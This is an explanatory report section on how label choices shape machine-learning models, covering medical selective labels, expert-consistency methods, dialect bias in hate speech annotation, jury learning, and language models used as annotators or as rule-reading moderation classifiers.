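| By race | 9% | 43% |
| By income | 16% | 32% |
| By education | 8% | 30% |

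This suggests that much of the extra pain comes from damage inside the knee, which the radiologists could have missed even if they had agreed on every grade.

The choice of training patients mattered as well as the label. On average, networks trained on diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. A network trained on the same number of X-rays, but none from Black patients, accounted for only 2.3 times as much.

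The result could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with worse grades are more likely to have surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that requires both severe pain and severe disease for surgery. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, and counted the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. But they did not test whether surgery would help these extra patients, and they could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

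The network might have relied on patterns unrelated to knee damage. Dartmouth Health describes a study that used X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans on the AUC measure from the previous section, where 0.5 is guesswork. A knee cannot show what someone eats or drinks, so the networks must have used other patterns in the images. Another network identified the clinic that took each X-ray with more than 95% accuracy. If clinics differ in their patients' race and pain, recognising the clinic would help a network predict pain.

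Pierson and colleagues checked for this problem and found no sign that their network relied on features specific to one recruitment site. Its scores also predicted pain among patients of the same race and social background. These checks make a shortcut less likely but can't rule out every one. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither explains most of the variation.

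### Outcomes that nobody records

Everyone in the knee study reported their pain, but in ordinary hospital records, a diagnosis often appears only if a doctor decided to test for it. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, policing and credit. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

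Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain and another 1,000 with nausea, and about 5% of each group has a blocked heart artery. Doctors test 300 of the patients with chest pain but only 20 of those with nausea.

| | Chest pain | Nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages among tested patients | 45 of 300 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Blockages among untested patients | 7 of 700 (1%) | 44 of 980 (4.5%) |
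| True risk for the whole group | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as healthy | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The hospital has results only for the patients the doctors tested. A model trained on those results would assign nausea twice the risk of chest pain, because the doctors tested only the most worrying cases of nausea. If the developer counts untested patients as healthy, the model would instead assign chest pain seven and a half times the risk of nausea, mostly because of whom the doctors chose to test.

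De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything the doctors knew. A common correction gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. It fails when doctors never test some kind of patient, because then no tested patients resemble them.

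### Which patients doctors test for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, addressed the problem by finding out what happened to the untested patients. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The definitive test for a blocked artery is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries and looks for blockages on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which makes the heart work harder. Doctors ordered one or both tests in 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

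They trained a model to predict which heart attack tests would be positive, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. Over-testing was easy to check, because every tested patient had a result. Only 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Sixty-two percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, and those in the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million, even though the average of $89,714 looks like reasonable value.

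Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest. They could see how a patient looked, and they often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the model did not use. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would yield 2,738 more positive results, in a sample where actual testing had found 266. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.

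Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors' decisions by what later happened to those patients. Among untested patients in the two highest-risk groups, 8.3% died or had another major heart problem within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all untested patients. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the 30-day risk reaches 2%.

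The doctors probably missed the danger in some of these patients, rather than recognising it and considering them too frail for treatment. If they had recognised it, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and painless. But among high-risk untested patients who did not have an ECG, 4.3% had a major heart problem or died.

The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some emergency teams order more tests than others, and patients do not choose which team is on duty. More testing brought no measurable benefit to patients as a whole. But high-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die in the following year, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. This comparison is not a randomised trial, and predicted risk varied very slightly between shifts. The scale of the problem is also uncertain, since the researchers'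 estimates of the number of missing tests range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number doctors already order.

### Why the doctors made the same mistakes

Doctors overtested patients who reported chest pain. These patients were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms in general, especially those typical of a heart attack, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs.

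Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared models of different complexity. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The doctors weighted those 49 variables fairly well. Their main mistake was ignoring many others that are each slightly informative about risk. Dawes described almost the opposite problem, in which experts pick the right factors but combine them badly.

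A system cloned from these doctors would learn to test patients with chest pain and to overlook the same high-risk patients the doctors missed. Pooling the doctors' decisions would not correct these shared errors. Copying only the more experienced doctors might help a little. Doctors tested slightly fewer low-risk patients and slightly more high-risk ones with each extra year of experience, though experience may not be the cause.

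Simply telling doctors to order fewer tests would do harm as well as good. Doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients on the shifts with the least testing, compared with 3.0% on the shifts with the most. For the highest-risk patients, the rates were 5.8% and 32.3%.

### Models that rank patients backwards

Selective labels can reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk, as well as distort the size of the risk. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict which of them would get a stent or bypass. The models did well on other catheterised patients, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. They were then used to predict who would die or have a serious heart problem within 30 days of 65,854 emergency visits without a test. The AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, which is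 worse than guessing and means that patients the models ranked as safer tended to be in more danger.

This happens because some heart disease does not show up on an ECG. In unstable angina, for example, the heart is short of blood but the ECG can look normal. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go together with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a bad sign, even though it is a good sign among untested patients.

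To test this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained more models on ECGs from a Chinese hospital, each to recognise a different diagnosis. They then applied these models to the same untested American patients.

| Diagnosis the model learned to recognise | AUC for serious events among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Completely blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.69 |
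| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.68 |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.31 |

Among the tenth of patients that the unstable angina model ranked as safest, 34.3% died or had a serious heart problem, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it ranked as most at risk. These events are an imperfect check on the model because some had nothing to do with a missed blockage. But a developer who scored the model only on tested patients would not have seen this large reversal.

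In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues also tried weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones. This prevented the reversal only when the weights accounted for the information that doctors had and the model lacked. Developers seldom have that information, so choosing a diagnosis that the ECG can reveal is more practical.

Sometimes the doctors' decision prevents the outcome from occurring. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated after their hearts had stopped. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have regained consciousness, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal problem, such as organ failure, came first. If a developer records all 1,429 as failing to recover, the model largely learns to predict when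 doctors withdraw or limit life support. Doctors who trusted its predictions would then withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

Shen and colleagues filled the gap with expert judgement. In an earlier project, three to five specialists had estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers trained a model on both the known outcomes and these estimates. Making it agree more closely with the specialists generally made it less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known. There is also no way to check the estimates. If specialists are too pessimistic because they have seldom seen such patients treated for long, a model trained on their estimates will be too pessimistic as well.

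### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

An outcome can be misleading even when it is recorded for everyone. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their health care would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that cost was a poor measure of illness, because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other $6,000. A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 would turn away the patient who already receives less care, even if its predictions were perfect.

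Child protection has a similar problem. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether a social worker should investigate. The county gives call workers a model that predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care or elsewhere away from home. Placement is a sign of serious danger, but many children at risk need other help, such as support for the family at home. If call workers relied too heavily on the model, the county might investigate mainly the cases that end with families being separated.

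### Following experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a compromise that copies the experts on cases where they nearly always make the same decision, and uses outcomes for the rest. Historical records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, so nobody can measure agreement directly. Their method estimates it in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the expert's decision from the case record.
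2. Pick out the cases where the model gives the decision that the expert made a probability above 95%.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and drop the cases where a few experts dominate. Otherwise the habits of one worker who handles all the night calls could look like general agreement.
4. Label the remaining cases with the experts' decision and all other cases with the outcome, then train the final model on these combined labels.

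They tested the method on 46,544 calls that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it introduced its model. The outcome label was whether the child was placed away from home within two years. They also had data on whether the social worker confirmed the allegation and whether the family was offered services, but used neither to train any model.

A model trained on the call workers' decisions was much better than one trained on placements at finding confirmed allegations and families who needed services, but much worse at predicting placements. The combined model did considerably better than the placement model on allegations and services, and predicted placements about as well. The share of calls involving a Black child was also similar among the quarter of calls that each model ranked highest, at 50% for the combined model and 49% for the placement model, compared with 40%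 of all calls.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers could score the models only on calls that workers had chosen to investigate, so selective labels affected the evaluation too. Deciding whether to confirm an allegation or offer services is also a professional judgement, so if call workers and social workers share a prejudice about some kind of family, a model that reproduces it would score well.

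### When consistent experts are wrong

The method assumes that consistent experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the records alone cannot show whether they are. They examined the risk that such experts are wrong in simulations that combined real emergency patients' vital signs with 20 invented experts' decisions about which patients needed priority. The table shows each model's AUC for identifying the patients who actually needed priority.

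| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reject 72% of one group of younger patients who need priority | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All reject every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The combined model does well even when every expert has the same bias, unless they act on it almost every time. In that case, the method counts the bias as expertise. If it were applied to Tesla's recordings, it would probably count rolling through stop signs as expert driving.

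This could happen in a hospital with the nausea patients from the earlier example. Doctors left 98% of them untested, which the method counts as consistent, so it would record those 980 patients as not needing a test. The final model would then learn a risk of 0.6% instead of 5%. For chest pain, where doctors tested 30% of patients, the method would use the test results, and the model would learn a risk of 15%. The model would rate chest pain as 25 times as dangerous as nausea, although the true risks are almost equal.

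A developer can reduce this danger by copying the experts only when they consistently decide to act, an option De-Arteaga and colleagues allow for. But this gives up one of the method's attractions, its labels for the kinds of patients that doctors never test. Following up some untested patients, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, would show whether the doctors are right not to test them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where every expert rejected every woman, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations of bias against women. A large shift is a warning but doesn't prove bias, because a model that stopped using cost as a stand-in for illness should select more Black patients.

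### Medical AI in hospitals

Doctors' mistakes can also affect an AI system while it is in use. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a system can push it toward accurate or harmful recommendations.

AI-written notes may add errors that no doctor made. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written material to real hospital records that predate such tools, then had language models summarise them. A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries found ten cases in which a diagnosis that the evidence did not support had passed from the notes into the summaries, which described all ten as possible diagnoses. The experiment does not show how often this happens in hospitals today, but a developer who trains a model on records containing AI-written notes could be copying an earlier model's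 guesses along with the doctors' judgements.

Better predictions do not necessarily help patients, and few studies measure whether they do. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that an AI system for reading ECGs identified severe heart attacks more accurately than standard triage at three American sites, with far fewer false alarms. This improvement in detection does not show that more patients survived.

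Two randomised trials in emergency departments examined what happened after doctors received the AI's advice. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in a large South Australian trial, AI advice on patients with suspected heart problems influenced doctors' decisions but did not improve clinical outcomes. In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, a risk score predicted patients' outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.84. Doctors saw the score after they had examined each patient and made a preliminary plan. According to ReachMD, they changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose scores they saw, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score.

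## Who labels hate speech

Hate speech attacks people because of their race, sex, religion or a similar trait. Anyone who trains a system to detect it has to rely on annotators' opinions, because no later event shows whether a post was hateful, in the way that a patient's later health can reveal a mistake every doctor made. Many developers use crowd workers, who label posts online for a small fee and need no special knowledge of the subject.

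### Activists and crowd workers

In 2016 the researcher Zeerak Waseem had two groups label the same 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. One group was made up of crowd workers and the other of feminist and anti-racism activists, whom Waseem treated as the experts.

The activists labelled about 15% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, compared with more than 25% for the crowd's majority vote. Agreement between the activists and that majority was 0.34 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous. A developer with a small budget for experts could therefore spend it on the tweets on which crowd workers disagree.

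Models trained on the activists' labels scored higher than models trained on the crowd's, but Waseem scored each model against labels from the same group that had labeled its training data. The result shows that the activists' labels were easier to predict, perhaps because the activists applied a more consistent standard, but it doesn't show whether those labels were more correct.

### How crowd labels penalise a dialect

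Crowd workers can also share a misunderstanding of the speaker's dialect. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, common among Black Americans, and some of its ordinary phrases sound rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in the dialect just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

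Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, then trained a classifier on each set.

| | Set of 24,783 tweets ("offensive") | Set of 99,996 tweets ("abusive") |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the dialect and the crowd's label | .42 | .35 |
| Classifier's false alarms, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
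| Classifier's false alarms, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |

A false alarm here is a tweet that got the label from a classifier but not from the crowd. The classifiers therefore produced a larger disparity than they would have by copying the crowd's labels exactly.

The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier matched the crowd's labels for 94.3% of the tweets in African American English but only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. These figures imply that the crowd had labelled at least 88% of the African American English tweets in the test data as offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by calling nearly all of them offensive.

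The bias carried over to new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, both classifiers applied their label more than twice as often to tweets in African American English. In another collection, where users had reported their own race, Black users' tweets were about 1.5 times as likely as white users' to get the "offensive" label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all showed the same kind of bias.

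The correlation does not prove that the crowd was wrong, because the researchers who built the first set had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that gave the same 1,351 tweets to new crowd workers under different versions of the instructions. Each tweet went to five workers, and each version had different workers. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

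| Instructions | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect given | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Prompt to consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing a tweet's dialect made workers significantly less likely to think the tweet could offend someone, but the effect on whether they were offended themselves could be due to chance. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. Still, some of the original labels would evidently have been different if the workers had known more about the author, and a classifier that sees only the text can't recover that information.

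Annotators' labels also vary with their beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### Why expertise is hard to define

Eye specialists can settle many disagreements by adjudication, because one can point to a microaneurysm that the others missed. With hate speech, it is less clear who should take part. Trained moderators know a platform's content rules, scholars know the history of slurs and coded phrases, and members of the targeted group know how people use a word among themselves and how it feels coming from a stranger. Someone can be an expert in one of these areas and a novice in the others. Researchers also use the word "expert" loosely; the "domain experts" in *Are LLMs Ready to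 Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) are three graduate students.

Experts can settle some questions of fact, such as whether a phrase is a coded insult or an in-joke. But two people who agree on what a post means and whom it hurts may still disagree about whether a platform should remove it, because one gives more weight to free speech and the other to protecting people from abuse. A developer could test doctors on cases with known answers, but there is no such answer key to show which of these two people is the better annotator. Counting users' complaints would not help much, since people who expect to be ignored may leave the platform without complaining.

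Experts do not always differ from the crowd in the same direction. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, every conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled the conversations.

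The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. So these experts were much stricter than the crowd, whereas Waseem's activists were more lenient. The tasks differed, since DICES also covers misinformation and brand promotion, where the experts' knowledge of the guidelines probably mattered more. But a developer who hires "experts" could get either a stricter or a more lenient system.

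A small panel's verdict depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32% of the time. With 104 raters, the figure is under 2%. The larger panel will almost always answer "safe", even though 40% of people disagree. Aroyo and colleagues publish each rater's age, sex and race so that developers can check whether a minority opinion is concentrated in one group. They acknowledge that sincere disagreement is still hard to tell from carelessness.

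### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose that developers decide openly whose opinions count. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment, much as a film service predicts each customer's ratings. The network uses the comment's text, the annotator's demographic groups and the annotator's own past ratings.
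2. Choose the composition of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.
3. Draw annotators at random who fit that description, predict each one's rating and average the predictions.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and take the median of the juries' averages as the verdict.

Guan and colleagues modelled eye doctors separately in much the same way, but they could choose the doctors' weights by measuring which weights gave the best predictions. Toxicity has no comparable measure, so in jury learning a person chooses the weights.

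Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, two annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories reduced it to 0.61, so the histories improved predictions more than demographics did. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

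The researchers then asked moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries. On average, the share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

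Part of the 13.6% may come from the change of network rather than the choice of jurors. The baseline was a different, less accurate network, which also did worse at predicting the average rating of real ten-person panels. Running the new network with the original mix of annotators would have separated the two effects. Because no reference standard exists, the experiment also cannot show that the reversed decisions were better.

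### Who chooses the jury

Jury learning leaves the value judgement to whoever allocates the jury seats. Suppose a comment contains an insult that only one group recognises, so its members rate the comment 4 and everyone else rates it 0. If the group has two of the twelve seats, the average is 0.67 and the comment stays up. If it has three, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic. The software can automatically find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, but it cannot determine whether two seats or three is fair. Averaging the ratings and setting the threshold at 1 are also value judgements.

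Gordon and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform might use its jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it, as parties can challenge the selection of jurors in an American court.

The criticism applies equally to ordinary training, where the annotators are in effect the jury. In this dataset, 74% of them were white because of who had signed up to label comments, and nobody had argued for that figure. Choosing a jury explicitly at least gives critics a decision to dispute, but whether that helps in practice depends on whether the platform lets outsiders see the decision and change it.

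### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models in place of crowd workers. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, using German TikTok comments about immigration. The annotators had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. A domain expert relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. As in Waseem's study, the crowd was most reliable when it was unanimous, and the expert agreed with it on 96.3% of those comments.

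The models labelled comments as hostile more often than people did. Crowd workers agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels in their sample, even with the question wording that worked best. On the small topic of border control, GPT-5.2 applied the label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 applied it 55 points more often. Both seem to have treated negative talk about borders as an attack on immigrants.

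GPT-5.2's labels were still useful for training. Hakimi and colleagues trained some small classifiers on 24,774 of them, which cost $28, and others on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The GPT-trained classifiers matched the crowd's majority better in three of four network designs. But 11% to 30% of their errors came with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for the human-trained classifiers. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss a larger share of the GPT-trained classifiers' errors.

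Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured how readily nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, see hate compared with thousands of human annotators. Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The researchers modelled the odds of giving answer k instead of the next milder one as

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

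where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's reluctance to see hate, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k. Lowering α by 0.7 doubles the odds of the harsher answer. All nine models had a lower α than the median person. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant, and so closer to people.

A single α does not fully describe the models. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would suggest, but were generally less ready to label a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. All nine also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

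The models' labels do not consistently match one demographic group's labels more closely than another's. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models with human annotators on four labelling tasks. The models' labels were closer to those of white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but closer to those of non-white annotators on one of the toxicity tasks. These gaps were small, and disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the annotators' sex, race or education did.

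A model can agree equally with Black and white annotators and still penalise Black authors. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same messages in standard and African American English. Eighteen rated the African American version as more toxic, by an average of 9 percentage points, and all 19 rated it as angrier. Yet when otherwise identical biographies differed only in the person's name, all 19 rated people with Black-associated names as more employable than people with white-associated names. A developer who tested for racial bias only by changing names could miss the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found seven years earlier.

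Models do better when asked what a group thinks on average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and checked the answers against labels from at least 50 members of each group. One model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' labels.

This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a few labels are a poor guide to a percentage. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer estimates that share with an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and averaging four women's answers reduces the error to 0.06. A model that is off by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, so it is about as accurate as four women. With 50 women, the error falls below 0.005, while asking the same model again barely helps. The researchers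 also warn that models may know too little about small or rarely studied groups, and that people sometimes have a right to be asked even if a model can predict their answers. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group doesn't replace asking its members either. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) found that models given such personas had biases significantly different from those of human annotators.

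Using several models may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models and experts judged replies to hateful posts. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their agreement with the experts was close to zero on whether a reply was suitable. The models' consensus would therefore mislead a developer who took it as a sign of accuracy.

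## Describing content versus applying a rule

Annotators from the same pool can give different answers depending on the question a developer asks. To enforce a rule against obscene comments, a developer could ask whether each comment contains obscene language, or could show annotators the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. People are more lenient when they apply the rule, even if it bans only obscene language and both questions should therefore get the same answers.

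### The same pictures, two questions

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with four invented sets of rules. Each set banned three features, and an item with any one of them broke the rules.

| Material | Banned features | Extra violations from the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | High skin exposure; text or pictures; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 points |
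| Photographs of meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Photographs of dogs | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15–20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about traits such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The researchers chose 2,000 items of each kind and recruited annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people answered each version of the question for each item. One group never saw the rules and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any of them. The other group read the rules, said whether the item broke them, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

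The two groups differed most often on borderline items. Their answers were significantly different on 38% of all meals, and on 63% of meals where at least a fifth of the people answering the factual question disagreed with the rest. Their answers differed significantly on only 3.5% of all comments.

Part of the gap could come from combining three answers, since someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will wrongly report at least one of the three 14% of the time. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people who applied the rules also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. For example, they were less likely to say that a plate held a lot of fried food.

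Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. The gap remained when they told the first group that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be wholesome. It also didn't matter whether they asked the second group about breaking the rules or complying with them, or whether people judged the features before or after the violation.

### How factual labels make a model harsher

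The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the judgement of people who had applied the rules. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate for all four kinds of material and wrongly reported more violations.

Suppose 55% of people asked to describe a meal say that it contains a lot of fried food, but only 40% of people asked to apply the rules say that it breaks them. A classifier that gives the most probable answer will reject the meal if it learned from the first group and accept it if it learned from the second. Hiring more annotators would not help, because the two groups' answers mostly differ in the same direction.

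The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. Developers work hard to avoid both problems, but they seldom record which question the annotators answered. Balagopalan and colleagues found signs that developers had used factual labels to enforce a construction-site dress code, rules for online exams and rules against toxic comments.

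The experiment does not show why people are more lenient when they apply a rule. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could harm someone. If a person considers a wrongful accusation c times as bad as a missed violation, the sensible policy is to report a violation only when its probability exceeds

c / (1 + c).

With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%. This would explain the direction of the gap, but nobody in the study faced a punishment, and the researchers did not vary the stakes. They also did not test professional moderators, and they chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary material, where most cases are clear.

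### Asking for opinions or enforcing instructions

Developers also have to decide how much freedom to give annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, where annotators are encouraged to give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, where they are all told to apply the same instructions. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

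| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions, so telling them to "apply the definition" is not enough to make them apply it the same way.

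Descriptive labelling suits a developer who wants to know what different people think, or to build something like the juries in the previous section. It needs many annotators per post, and careless answers are hard to tell from sincere ones. Prescriptive labelling suits a platform that has to enforce one set of content rules. If annotators disagree, either someone misread the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix both problems. However, annotators can also agree when the guidelines themselves are wrong.

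Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice open, as most developers had done, because the resulting labels reflect neither people's views nor a consistent standard. Their terms do not match the distinction in *Judging facts, judging norms*. The annotators they gave detailed guidelines judged whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech, which Balagopalan and colleagues would still call a factual question. A platform that wants labels for enforcement should probably both give annotators the full rules and ask whether the post breaks them.

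### Models that read the rules

A classifier trained on labels learns the content rules only from what the labelled posts have in common, so a change in the rules usually requires new labels and more training. Language models can instead read the rules each time they judge a post.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models of this kind, which anyone can download. A decision has three steps:

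1. The developer supplies the content rules and the post. A gaming forum might supply a rule about discussing cheats, for example.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about how the rules apply to the post.
3. It gives a verdict, which the developer can use to remove the post, send it to a moderator or do nothing.

Human judgement still shapes the process. OpenAI based these models on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct verdicts.

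OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on its hardest test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. An answer counted only if the model judged the text correctly under several sets of rules at once, so these scores can be much lower than the model's accuracy on each set. For example, with five sets and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

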